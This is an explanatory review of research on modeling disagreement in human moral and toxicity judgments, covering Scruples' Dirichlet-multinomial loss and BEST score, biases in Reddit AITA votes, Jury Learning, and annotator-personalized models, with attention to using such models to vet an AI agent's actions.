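A network can't learn the right concentration from a single anecdote. If the vote is 7–8, the loss on that anecdote keeps falling as *A* grows, provided that the average share stays at 7/15. Larger values can raise the loss only because the network has to give similar outputs for anecdotes it represents similarly. A small *A* fits a group of such anecdotes better if their votes were 7–8, 14–1 and 2–13, and a large *A* fits better if they all split about evenly.

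The layer also needs several votes per item, because with one vote the formula reduces to *α_j* / *A* and the concentration drops out of the loss. Most Social Chemistry rules had only one annotator, so Delphi's developers couldn't have used this method on most of their data.

The loss also doesn't control what the network predicts for a story unlike any in its training data. The network might return (40, 40) with no basis for that prediction. The concentration therefore measures one kind of model uncertainty, which is how much the votes vary among training examples that the network can't tell apart. The paper tends to call it the model's uncertainty in general, which is too broad.

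*Norms*, the Allen Institute for AI's online demo of the models, includes sample outputs. When the model compares volunteering at a school with fighting with a sibling, it outputs parameters of 0.58 and 12.40. These imply that, on average, about 96% of people would consider the fight less ethical, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Another example is an anecdote that reads, in full, "I never text my friends back. I always forget." Adding the parameters for "author" and "everybody" gives an average of 42% who would blame the author, but the standard deviation is 25 points. A softmax would have returned 42% without showing how uncertain the estimate was.

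### The best score any model could get

Lourie and colleagues score the models by soft-label cross-entropy. Even a perfect model scores above zero when people disagree, so a score of 1.03 is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it comes from that disagreement.

Lourie and colleagues estimate the score of an oracle, an imaginary model that has the true vote shares for every anecdote but not the particular votes in the dataset. They call this estimate BEST, for "Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus". They use it instead of the conventional comparison with people because it is hard to get a person to predict a whole vote distribution, and one person's verdict is a poor guide to a divided community.

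The true shares are unknown, so Scruples estimates them in two stages. It first fits one Dirichlet distribution to the votes on all the anecdotes together, which gives a prior that describes how divided anecdotes typically are. It then adds each anecdote's vote counts to the prior's parameters, which gives a posterior that shows which true shares are plausible for that anecdote. Scruples draws a set of shares from every anecdote's posterior, scores them against the actual votes, and averages the scores over thousands of repetitions.

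Suppose there are two classes and the prior is (1, 1). For the 7–8 vote on the cheating friend, the posterior is (8, 9), and the oracle's expected loss is 0.72. In another anecdote, the author closes the door in a salesperson's face, and all seven voters side with the author. The posterior is (8, 1) and the expected loss is 0.125. The loss is above zero because seven matching votes don't prove that everyone agrees. BEST averages these expected losses over the dataset.

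The same procedure works for accuracy. The Allen Institute for AI's online calculator, *What's the BEST performance on your data?*, gives the example of a tiny dataset with votes of 3–1 and 4–0, for which the oracle's expected accuracy is 89%. With votes of 3–2 and 5–0, the expected accuracy drops to 76%, because a 3–2 majority could easily have gone the other way.

Lourie and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data where they knew the oracle's real score. The error in cross-entropy was about 0.1% on data that resembled the anecdotes, 1.1% with only three votes per item, and 0.4% when the true shares didn't follow a single Dirichlet distribution. The method also assumes that people vote independently and that the number of votes on an item is unrelated to how people judge it. Both assumptions are doubtful on Reddit, and the simulations didn't test what happens when they fail.

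### Keeping the votes helped, but only slightly

The strongest models used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. These are the cross-entropy scores on the test sets, where lower is better:

| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on majority labels | 1.046 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa with the Dirichlet-multinomial layer | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Estimated best possible (BEST) | 0.742 | 0.498 |

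The new layer closed about 5% of the gap between the majority-label model and the estimated best on the anecdotes, and about 14% on the pairs.

Even that improvement probably came from keeping all the votes rather than from the Dirichlet layer. Lourie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on ordinary soft labels and compared the methods on the development set. Soft labels and the Dirichlet layer both scored 1.027 on the anecdotes, compared with 1.043 for majority labels, and both scored 0.570 on the pairs. With BERT, an older language model, soft labels did very slightly better than the Dirichlet layer on both tasks. These differences are small and the paper gives no error bars, so they are weak grounds for ranking the two methods.

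How the votes enter the loss also matters. Treating each vote as a separate training example scored 1.045 on the anecdotes, no better than majority labels, probably because a story with thousands of votes then counts hundreds of times more than a typical one. Soft labels give every story the same weight. The Dirichlet layer's weighting is somewhere in between, and Lourie and colleagues suggest that weighting the stories more evenly might improve its results.

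Most of the gap on the anecdotes remained whichever loss they used. RoBERTa was not much better than a forecast that ignores the story. Lourie and colleagues' baseline of this kind scored 1.609, the same as a uniform guess over five classes, which is too weak a comparison. Always predicting the overall vote shares in the table of verdicts above would score about 1.13, assuming that stories with many votes have roughly the same mix of verdicts as the rest. RoBERTa covered only about a quarter of the distance from that score to the estimated best. On the pairs, it covered more than 60% of the distance from a coin flip, which scores 0.693, to the estimated best.

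Lourie and colleagues conclude that the models had more trouble understanding complicated stories than learning basic moral judgments. The results on the pairs support this, since RoBERTa with the new layer came close to human performance (0.783 against 0.804 on F1, a measure of how well verdicts match the majority labels). On the anecdotes, the best model scored 0.305 and people scored 0.490. The models could process only 512 tokens at a time, and the average anecdote has about 410 words and punctuation marks, so they probably missed part of many longer stories. But the anecdotes also have five classes instead of two, and their votes come from an open forum instead of screened workers. Some of the remaining gap may be due more to how Reddit users vote than to how well RoBERTa processes long stories.

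### Does the concentration predict anything?

The main argument for the layer is that it separates division among voters from model uncertainty, but this is untested on Scruples. Cross-entropy on the average shares can't test it because it ignores the concentration. Lourie and colleagues plotted some predicted distributions as illustrations but didn't test whether the model made larger errors when its concentration was low.

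Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, ran a comparison that comes closer. Using about 16,000 video clips of faces, each with ten votes on which of seven emotions it shows, they trained one model with the Dirichlet-multinomial loss and an otherwise identical one with a loss equivalent to soft labels. The two models had almost the same accuracy (71.8% and 71.6%) and fit the vote shares about equally well. But the Dirichlet-multinomial model had a lower calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy (0.036, compared with 0.052).

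They also checked whether a low concentration indicated that the model had misclassified a clip. They measured this by the chance that a misclassified clip has a lower concentration than a correctly classified one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The soft-label model scored 0.51, as expected, since its loss never trains the concentration. The Dirichlet-multinomial model scored 0.64, so its concentration contains some information about errors, but not enough to rely on by itself. Wang and colleagues caution that the concentration can also be low because a clip is blurry or because ten votes are too few.

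In their simulations, the correlation between the estimated and true concentrations rose from 0.20 with five votes per item to 0.41 with twenty. Scruples has a median of eight. A developer who wants this signal for everyday actions would therefore need larger panels than most datasets have, much as Kohli found for identifying which items divide people.

Other researchers have applied similar methods outside ethics. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) predicts a separate Dirichlet distribution for each spoken utterance and adds a soft-label loss to stabilize training. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) fits a Dirichlet-multinomial model to crowd workers' image labels, then trains a network to predict the resulting distributions.

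The method has had less visible influence on research on moral judgment. The Allen Institute for AI's leaderboard for Scruples lists only two models, both from Lourie and colleagues. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting language models, still uses the Scruples data. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps the full vote distributions for 22,451 newer dilemmas from the same forum.

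### Reddit votes as a sample of opinion

The people who vote on r/AmItheAsshole chose to join the forum, open a particular story and write a comment. In August 2019, a few months after the period that Scruples covers, more than 15,000 users answered a survey for VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides*. Of these, 77% were aged 18 to 34, 68% lived in North America, over 80% were white and about three-quarters placed themselves left of center. The respondents also volunteered, and they made up only about 1.5% of users, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the forum is clearly not a cross-section of any country.

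The community's voters may not represent its readers. Just over half of the respondents had never posted or commented, and only 3.6% commented frequently. Respondents who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to say they enjoyed judging others publicly. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that voters may have somewhat different values from silent readers.

Scruples also leaves out agreement expressed through upvotes, because Lourie and colleagues counted only comments. The forum's rules encourage users to upvote a comment whose verdict they share, and many people presumably do that instead of writing the same verdict again. The counts could therefore understate support for a popular verdict, especially on a story where an early commenter said what most people were thinking.

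The voters also hear only one side. A person who describes their own conflict tends to include the facts that excuse them, which may partly explain why voters blamed the other person almost twice as often as they blamed the author. The vote shares measure reactions to the author's account, and the vote might have been different if the salesperson had described the same event. An agent's description of its own proposed action could be slanted in a similar way.

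Votes on the forum aren't independent, since users can read earlier comments before they write their own. The comments appear below the reply box, which may reduce their influence a little. According to *amitheasshole flairs*, a set of forum statistics from 2022 and 2023, the eventual top comment appeared on average 14.5 minutes after the post, so most voters probably had a chance to see it.

Seeing other people's verdicts changes some moral judgments. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from the forum. They then showed some participants how Reddit users had voted, without any of the arguments, and asked everyone to judge again. Participants who saw the votes switched verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of their judgments, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Among those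 who saw the votes, the rate was 27.3% for people in the minority and 7.9% for people in the majority.

Evidence from the forum itself is harder to interpret. The forum posts an official verdict 18 hours after each story appears, based on upvotes. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, compared comments before and after that point in 4,695 threads. Later commenters tended to stay on the same side, positive or negative, but moved away from the exact verdict that had won. Goglia and colleagues interpret this as resistance to the majority. However, only 1% of users gave a new verdict after the announcement, so the comparison is mostly between different people, and those who comment after the verdict may be more contrary. The finding also doesn't show what happens in the first 18 hours, when many votes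 come in. Chen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on whether seeing votes changes minds, because they assigned participants at random.

If voters do copy each other, the Dirichlet-multinomial layer's output is hard to interpret, because its formula also describes a process in which each vote makes the next vote for the same side more likely. With parameters of (1, 1), the first voter is equally likely to choose either side. The second voter has a two-thirds chance of agreeing with the first, and after three matching votes the fourth has a four-fifths chance of agreeing. The vote totals from this process have exactly the same distribution as independent votes on stories whose true shares are unknown. So from the totals alone, a low concentration could mean either that the network can't predict how people would judge a story or that early commenters strongly influenced the result.

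Copying would also make the estimated best score misleading. If a story would divide people evenly in private but an early comment tips the public vote to 14–1, BEST infers near-agreement and assigns the oracle a low loss. No model that reads only the story could match that loss, because the text doesn't show which comment came first. Copying may explain part of the gap between 1.030 and 0.742, but calculating how much would require private votes on the same stories.

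The uneven number of votes adds another difficulty. The median is only eight, and eight independent voters from an evenly split community would produce a result of 6–2 or more lopsided about 29% of the time, so many stories that look fairly settled could be contested. Vote splits are more reliable for stories with many votes, but such stories are unusual. In a similar collection from the forum, Chen and colleagues found at least 50 verdicts on only 9,998 of 102,998 posts. Stories that attract so many comments may well be more outrageous or more divisive than the rest, so a developer who kept only those might get better estimates for a less typical set of actions.

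## Jury learning: choosing whose judgments decide

Even with hundreds of independent votes on every action, a pooled distribution would not show who objects. Suppose a minority group makes up 20% of annotators. On one action, 30% of the minority and 30% of everyone else object. On another, the whole minority objects, along with 12.5% of everyone else. Both actions split 70/30 overall, so a model trained on vote shares gets the same target for both. A developer might well want to treat the second one differently, since everyone in one group objects to it.

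*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a classifier for detecting toxic comments on social media that predicts each annotator's judgment separately and lets its operator choose which annotators count. Twelve jurors decide each case, as in a US court, but they never see or discuss the comment because the model predicts what each of them would say.

### From twelve seats to a verdict

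The model starts with three embeddings, which are sets of numbers representing the comment's text, the groups an annotator belongs to (such as race, gender and political affiliation), and the individual annotator. The group embedding lets the model learn from similar people when an annotator has given few ratings. The individual embedding captures how that annotator differs from others in those groups.

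A network designed for recommender systems then combines the three. Predicting how someone will rate a comment is much like predicting how they will rate a film, except that nobody has rated this film yet, so the prediction has to start from its content. The main component is a series of "cross layers", which have this standard form:

*x*_(*l*+1) = *x*_0 ⊙ (*W_l* *x_l* + *b_l*) + *x_l*

Here *x*_0 is the combined input, *x_l* is the output of the previous layer, *W_l* and *b_l* are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The multiplication lets the effect of a trait depend on the text. For example, being LGBTQ+ might raise a person's predicted rating of a comment about trans people but not of one about football. The output is a rating from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and training minimizes the squared difference between this output and the annotator's rating.

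The operator then fills each of the twelve seats by specifying one trait, several traits, or a particular annotator. These choices can also depend on the topic. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news site that gives four seats to women whenever an article is about women's rights.

For each comment, the software randomly draws annotators who fit the jury's seats and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this 100 times and takes the median of the averages. If the median is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"), the verdict is "toxic". Using the median limits the error when the model is badly wrong about a few jurors, but it doesn't help when the model is wrong about most of them in the same way. The operator can also see how many of the 100 juries would have decided differently.

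Over many draws, the result settles near an average of the groups' predicted ratings, weighted by each group's seats. If the minority gets six of the twelve seats, the expected share of jurors who object stays at 30% for the first action above and rises to 56% for the second. A system that blocks an action when most jurors object would now block only the second.

### Searching for a jury that would disagree

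An operator may also want to know how much a verdict depends on the jury. Gordon and colleagues search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse it. If group *k* has *p_k* seats now and *p_k\** seats in the altered jury, the search minimizes

Σ (*p_k* − *p_k\**)²

The new seat counts must still add up to twelve, and the new average rating, Σ *p_k\** *s_k* / 12, must fall on the other side of the threshold, where *s_k* is the predicted rating for group *k*. Because the changes in seat counts are squared, taking one seat from each of two groups adds less to the total than taking two from one group.

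Suppose the minority starts with two seats, close to its share of annotators. On the action that the whole minority rejects, 27% of the jury is then expected to object. This rises to 49% with five minority seats and 56% with six, so reversing the verdict takes four more minority seats. On the other action, 30% of the jury is expected to object however the seats are divided, so reallocating them can't reverse the verdict.

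A vetting model could use this search to find actions that divide one group from another, but it would miss actions that divide people within every group. If 45% of each group objects, moving jury seats between groups does not change the verdict, even though people are almost evenly split. The operator could search over individual annotators instead, but for almost any action that divides people, some set of twelve annotators would reverse the verdict.

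### How well the model predicts each juror

The ratings come from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings per comment. The researchers oversampled comments that had divided people in a pilot survey, and all five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. Changing the jury therefore probably matters more on this dataset than on a random sample of comments.

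Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments it had not seen. The table gives the average difference between the predicted rating and each annotator's actual rating, on the scale from 0 to 4:

| Annotators | Standard model | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The standard model predicts the same rating of a comment for every annotator, and it was least accurate for Black annotators. Jury learning nearly closed that gap. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so less than a third of the overall improvement came from group membership. The rest came from learning how individual annotators rate comments.

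Group membership may contribute even less than that. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that Gordon's team never tested a version with individual identities and no groups. Orlikowski's team ran this kind of comparison with a different model on part of the same data. Adding gender, age, education or sexual orientation to a model that already learned from each person's ratings did not significantly improve it, and the real groups did no better than randomly shuffled ones.

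This is a problem for anyone who wants to add a new person to the jury, such as an agent's principal. Without any ratings from that person, the model must rely mostly on their groups, and its error is likely to be closer to 0.81 than to 0.61. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) retested the design on five datasets in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity ratings. In their version of that dataset, only 40% of annotators overlapped between training and testing, compared with at least 85% in the other four. They didn't isolate the cause, but a plausible explanation is the lack of earlier ratings from the test annotators.

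Predictions for whole juries are more accurate than predictions for single jurors, because some errors cancel out. For 550 sets of ten annotators who had rated the same comment, the predicted average was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. If the errors for the ten jurors were independent, we would expect an error of roughly 0.61/√10, or 0.19. The model therefore probably makes similar mistakes about several jurors, and drawing more juries can't fix those mistakes.

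### What happened when moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 people who moderate communities on Discord or Reddit to design a jury for an imaginary platform, allocating seats by race, gender and political affiliation. Two misunderstood the "other" option, which left 16 usable juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors.

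On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about the reversed comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. If a share *p* of people call a comment toxic, two of them disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so these rates correspond to splits of about 63/37 and 75/25. Because annotators also often disagreed about the comments whose verdicts stayed the same, a vetting model that treated only the reversed cases as contested would miss many others.

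The 13.6% also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing jurors, because the study compared the moderators' juries with a different model. Jury learning gives different predictions from that model even for the same annotators, so some decisions would probably have changed even if the moderators' juries had matched the dataset's demographics exactly. Running the jury model with seats in those proportions would have separated the two effects. The greater disagreement about reversed comments has a similar weakness, since divisive comments tend to have average ratings near the threshold, where any change of model can reverse the decision.

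Gordon and colleagues don't report how many reversals went from "not toxic" to "toxic" and how many went the other way. Six of the moderators expected their juries to call more comments toxic. The direction matters a lot for a vetting model, because one kind of reversal stops actions and the other lets them through.

### Do the same seats help a minority principal?

Toxicity ratings are meant to protect the people a comment is about, and ten of the moderators said they gave priority to groups targeted in the sample comments. People in some of those groups flag more comments as toxic. Kumar and colleagues found that being LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds of rating a random comment as toxic by 1.64, with other traits held constant, which would raise a 30% flagging rate to about 41%. Having been a target of toxic content multiplied the odds by 1.48, and belonging to a racial or ethnic minority by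 only 1.13. Giving these groups more jury seats therefore tends to get more comments blocked, but that isn't true of every minority group. Non-binary annotators, whose representation the moderators increased most, didn't differ significantly from men in their odds of rating a comment as toxic.

A system that follows the majority may block a request that the principal's own minority community finds acceptable. Suppose a principal who keeps the Sabbath asks an agent to move a work call from Friday evening at short notice. The principal's community makes up 20% of annotators, and all of them find this acceptable, while 75% of the other annotators find it inconsiderate. Overall, 60% object, so the system blocks the request. Giving the principal's community five of the twelve jury seats lowers the expected share of jurors who object to 44%, and the request goes through.

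So the method can remove blocks as easily as it adds them, provided that the operator seats the right people. The moderators' rule of giving seats to those at risk of harm would point toward the colleagues on the call, since they are the ones whose evening changes. That would make a block more likely. With a toxic comment, the people who need protection are usually the people it targets. An agent's action can affect both the principal and other people, and they may want opposite verdicts. (How to weigh a wrongly blocked action against a wrongly allowed one is a separate question.)

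The closest parallel in toxicity research is a person whose own harmless post gets flagged. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined ratings of posts in African American English, a dialect that toxicity classifiers often mistake for abuse. Black and white annotators didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts, so seating more Black jurors might not prevent the false flags. Politics made more difference. In the larger of two sets of posts, conservative annotators rated the dialect as more offensive than liberal ones did. In the smaller set, they rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. Replacing liberal jurors with conservative ones could therefore block more posts in African American English and fewer anti-Black posts.

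Judgments of everyday conduct also vary between groups. In the ratings that Santy and colleagues collected, where 0 means "it's okay", women gave "telling a woman what to do" an average of −1.33 and men gave it −0.38. Christians gave "going to church to practice your religion" 1.33, while people with no religion gave it 0.05. Adding women to a jury could get the first action blocked, while more Christians would raise the second action's rating without changing the decision, since it would be allowed anyway. These averages come from few people, but they show why an operator can't tell from a list of seats whether a jury will be strict or lenient.

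A jury chosen by demographics is also a poor substitute for one particular principal. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, across three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Demographic information did improve predictions of average ratings for groups and for the whole population, where individual differences partly cancel out. A jury of the principal's demographic peers can therefore estimate what those peers think on average, but the principal may easily disagree with them.

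Defining jury seats by more traits might help, since *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of traits explain much more than single traits do. But the number of matching annotators falls quickly as traits are added. Only 54 of the more than 11,000 annotators in Gordon's test set were Hispanic, male and conservative, and the team had to drop an average of 4% of the seats in moderators' juries because too few people in the dataset fit them.

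An operator could instead choose jurors by their opinions. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted toxicity ratings about as well from three facts (a person's race, which social media they used, and whether they considered toxic posts a problem) as from a full demographic profile. For an agent, asking principals how much initiative an assistant should take might help predict their judgments more than knowing their age or gender. This is a guess, since the study covered only offensive text.

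Jury learning would also need suitable data on everyday actions. Social Chemistry mostly has one annotator per rule, and Reddit votes come without demographic details. Santy's ratings are a closer match, but they cover only 300 actions, which is very few for training a model to handle whatever an agent might propose.

### Who chooses the jury?

One objection to jury learning is that it just moves the value judgment to the operator. An operator who wants a lenient classifier can pick lenient jurors and present the result as a jury's verdict. Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator could leave out a relevant group, by accident or on purpose, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They also warn that companies might use juries to avoid responsibility for their decisions.

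"Jury Learning" argues that every classifier already has a jury. In the toxicity dataset, that jury is 74% white, and nobody chose it deliberately. Jury learning makes the choice visible so that people can debate it. The paper describes this as a form of procedural justice, which concerns whether the process is right and doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. It calls for organizations to publish the composition of their juries and let anyone test how other juries would decide. It compares the resulting debate to a Batson challenge, in which a party to a US court case objects that the other side removed jurors for an impermissible reason, such as race.

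This is a good answer to anyone who thinks majority labels are neutral, but a less convincing one to the worry about operators, because publishing a jury doesn't give anyone the power to change it. In a US court, both sides take part in selecting jurors, whereas jury learning by default leaves the selection to one person, as Gordon's team acknowledges. They suggest that the people affected could take part, and in their news-site example the site's owner eventually brings in community members. But she first tries out several juries and picks one whose decisions make more sense to her.

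A critic can search for a jury that would reverse a decision to see how fragile the decision is, but an operator can use the same search to find which seats to change to get the decision they want. A sensible precaution would be to fix the jury's composition before looking at its verdicts, which for a vetting model means before the agent proposes anything.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein try to remove the operator from individual decisions. They worry that operators may not recognize which group a comment targets and may choose jurors who confirm their own views. Their system predicts the targeted group from the text, then how members of that group would rate the comment. On 100 comments that they labeled by hand, it identified the exact list of targeted groups 58% of the time and at least part of the list 81% of the time. Its error in predicting the targeted group's average rating was 0.59, compared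 with 0.76 for a model that did not use information about the annotators.

Automation makes the selection more consistent, but someone still had to decide that the targeted group's opinion should count most. Fleisig's team argues openly for that rule, saying that these people bear the harm and know most about it. The rule is reasonable for hate speech. For the Friday call, an automatic system would first need a rule about whether the principal or the colleagues should fill the jury seats, and predicting their ratings, however accurately, would not provide that rule.

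## Predicting how each person judges everyday conduct

If the principal's own opinion should decide, a vetting model has to predict that person's judgment rather than a group's. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, using r/AmItheAsshole, the source of the Scruples data. They predicted which verdict each user would give, whereas Scruples predicts how the votes on a story divide.

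The dataset includes only two kinds of verdict (the post's author was at fault, or wasn't) and only users who had given more than five. It contains about 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 users on 21,000 posts, or roughly ten per post and sixteen per user. About 70% of the verdicts cleared the post's author. Nobody surveyed these users, so most of what a model can learn about them must come from their other comments on the forum.

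Plepi and colleagues tried five ways of adding information about the user to a model that takes a post's title as input. The simplest attaches an ID code. Another puts a random sample of the user's comments, up to 100 tokens, in front of the title. A third uses SBERT, a network that turns a text into 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and represents the user by the average over all their comments. A fourth trains a network to predict who wrote a comment and represents the user by how often it attributes their comments to each person in the data. The last links users who commented on the same posts and combines each user's representation with those of the users they are linked to.

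### New posts and new users

The choice of test data affected the results more than the choice of method. In one test, the researchers held back whole posts, so the training data included the users but not the situations. In another, they held back users, so the training data included other people's verdicts on the posts but none from the test users. The table gives accuracy and then macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts and so drops when a model predicts the rarer one poorly.

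| What the model gets about the user | New posts | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; always answers "not at fault" | 71 / 41 | 70 / 41 |
| ID code | 66.7 / 55.0 | 84.3 / 81.1 |
| Random comments | 69.6 / 52.9 | 70.2 / 41.2 |
| Average of all comments | 66.5 / 56.2 | 86.0 / 83.2 |
| Authorship network | 68.4 / 56.1 | 85.2 / 82.3 |
| Links to other users | 67.8 / 54.4 | 85.6 / 82.7 |

(The 41s follow from the share of each verdict. Plepi and colleagues give a macro F1 baseline of 50, which is the score for guessing at random in those proportions.)

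Most of the methods seem to predict new users' judgments better than those of users in the training data, because the models have learned how other people voted on the same posts. The ID method reached 84.3% on new users, even though an ID code that never appeared in training contains no information about its owner. This is in effect the score of a model that ignores who is judging, and adding the users' comments raised it by at most 1.7 points.

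On new posts, no method was as accurate as always answering "not at fault", although all five had a better macro F1. The new-post test is more relevant to vetting because an agent will often propose actions that no annotator has judged. A newly installed vetting model would face a new action and a new principal together, which neither test covers. Plepi and colleagues explain that the posts and users are so interconnected that separating both would have meant discarding data.

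The models lack the user's reaction to the post itself. A model given the user's comment on a new post, with the words announcing the verdict removed, predicted the verdict correctly 83% of the time without any personal history.

Plepi and colleagues also conclude that personalization helps more with family conflicts (macro F1 of 64.5 to 67.9, depending on the method) than with conflicts between strangers or co-workers (58.6 to 61.6). But they didn't train a model that ignores the user for comparison, so the scores may be higher just because family conflicts are easier to predict.

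### Which comments help

Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, supplied the missing comparison on the same Reddit data. These are their scores on new posts:

| Comments from the user | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| All | 65.9 | 55.9 |
| Five at random | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| Five most similar to the post | 71.4 | 62.6 |

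Averaging a user's entire comment history was no better than ignoring the user. (The paper's text describes "no comments" as the worst option, but its results put "all comments" slightly lower.) Choosing the five comments closest in meaning to the new post raised accuracy by 4.4 points and macro F1 by 6.6. Those comments probably concern similar conflicts, so they come close to showing how the user judged similar conduct. Averaging hundreds of comments would obscure this information.

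The model used only five comments per person, but it picked them from each user's history, which averaged more than 250. Five random comments better represent what a newcomer could offer, and they barely changed the accuracy.

Henderson and colleagues also sorted comments by what they disclosed about the user. Comments that mentioned demographics gave a macro F1 of 58.6, and those that expressed attitudes gave 57.4. Comments about experiences or relationships added almost nothing. The sorting was crude, since "I think thats a good plan" counted as an attitude, and three-quarters of the most useful comments fit none of the four categories.

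### Learning from thousands of judgments per person

Predictions improve much more when each person has labeled a lot of data. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets on seven topics, labeled by 23 trained annotators who averaged more than 5,000 tweets each. For each of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), the annotators marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. They judged what a text expressed, not whether conduct was acceptable, so the results are only indirect evidence about vetting.

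Their baseline ignores the annotator. BERT encodes tweet *i*, and a linear layer converts the encoding into three raw scores *l_i*, one per label. The simpler of their two personalized models adds three numbers for annotator *j*:

*l*′_*ij* = *l_i* + *B_j*

These numbers capture how readily the annotator uses each label, whatever the tweet. The larger model compresses the encoding into 256 features *z_i* and gives every annotator a separate output layer:

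*l*′_*ij* = *W_j* *z_i* + *b_j*

That takes 771 numbers per annotator and allows two people to react differently to the same feature of a text.

On new tweets from the same annotators, average macro F1 rose from 62.6 for the baseline to 66.8 for the simpler model and 72.8 for the larger one. Purity improved most (56.3 to 72.9) and fairness least (69.7 to 74.9). When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned *B_j* with a count of how often each annotator used each label, performance was about the same. So a record of each annotator's labeling habits is enough to produce the first four points of F1 improvement, without any insight into their values.

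The further gain from separate output layers may not carry over to new subjects. Some groups of annotators never labeled the same tweets. When the researchers averaged the predictions of all 23 output layers for every tweet, the averages matched the aggregated labels substantially worse than the baseline did. They attribute this partly to using layers on kinds of tweets that the corresponding annotators had never seen. A layer trained on a principal's preferences about calendars might similarly fail to predict their preferences about purchases.

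Ren and colleagues have no special method for annotators with few labels. All annotators share the encoder, and a standard penalty discourages large weights. The simpler model has a second penalty, which keeps the average of the *B_j* near zero:

‖(1/*N*) Σ *B_j*‖²

As a result, *l_i* alone describes a roughly average annotator and would be a sensible fallback for someone who hasn't labeled anything yet. But all 23 annotators appear in both the training and test data, so the results don't show how well that fallback works for a new annotator.

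### What the designs need from a newcomer

Ren's larger model closely resembles a design that Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran introduced in 2022, which puts one output head per annotator on a shared encoder. Each label trains the encoder and only the head of the annotator who gave it, so a new annotator has no head until they have labeled enough items to train one. The 2022 experiments used datasets with fewer than a hundred annotators, and Plepi and colleagues report that the design required too much computation for thousands. Labels per annotator are also scarce at that scale. On the Reddit data, a linear head that chooses between two verdicts would have 1,538 weights to learn from about sixteen labels.

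Annotator embeddings, which jury learning also uses, need fewer parameters per person. The model learns a short vector *e_j* for each annotator, joins it to the text's encoding *h*(*x*), and passes both through one shared network, *f*([*h*(*x*); *e_j*]). People with similar vectors get similar predictions, so the model can use what it learned from one person to predict another's judgments. But a new annotator still has no vector until the system builds one from their judgments or other writing, as Plepi and colleagues did with comments.

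Parappan and Henao (2025), in *Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors*, ask for no judgments from a newcomer. For each text, a language model writes two values that might lead someone to call it safe and two that might lead someone to call it unsafe. SBERT encodes the four descriptions, and their average *f*(*x_i*) represents the text. The annotator's background, such as gender, age, race, education and country, becomes a second vector *g*(*t_j*). A network then estimates

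*p̂_ij* = P(unsafe | *f*(*x_i*), *g*(*t_j*))

Repeating this for every annotator gives a distribution of predictions for the text. The value descriptions are about hypothetical raters, so the model's only information about the actual person is their background. Two people with the same background therefore get the same prediction.

Parappan and Henao tested the model on three datasets of offensive or unsafe text. On 990 chatbot conversations, its AUC was 0.74. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of "unsafe" to a random "unsafe" judgment than to a random "safe" one. A text-only model scored 0.65 and the multi-head design 0.66. The correlation between the predicted and actual share of "unsafe" judgments was 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the text-only model.

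However, they held back only texts for testing, not people. In one of the other datasets, each of the 104 annotators had nine background attributes, so many combinations probably belonged to just one person. A model can then learn that person's habits and appear to have learned something about a group.

### Demographics, stated values or past judgments

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, checked for this problem. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They then trained Llama 3 8B, a 2024 language model, on the text alone or on the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID code, or both.

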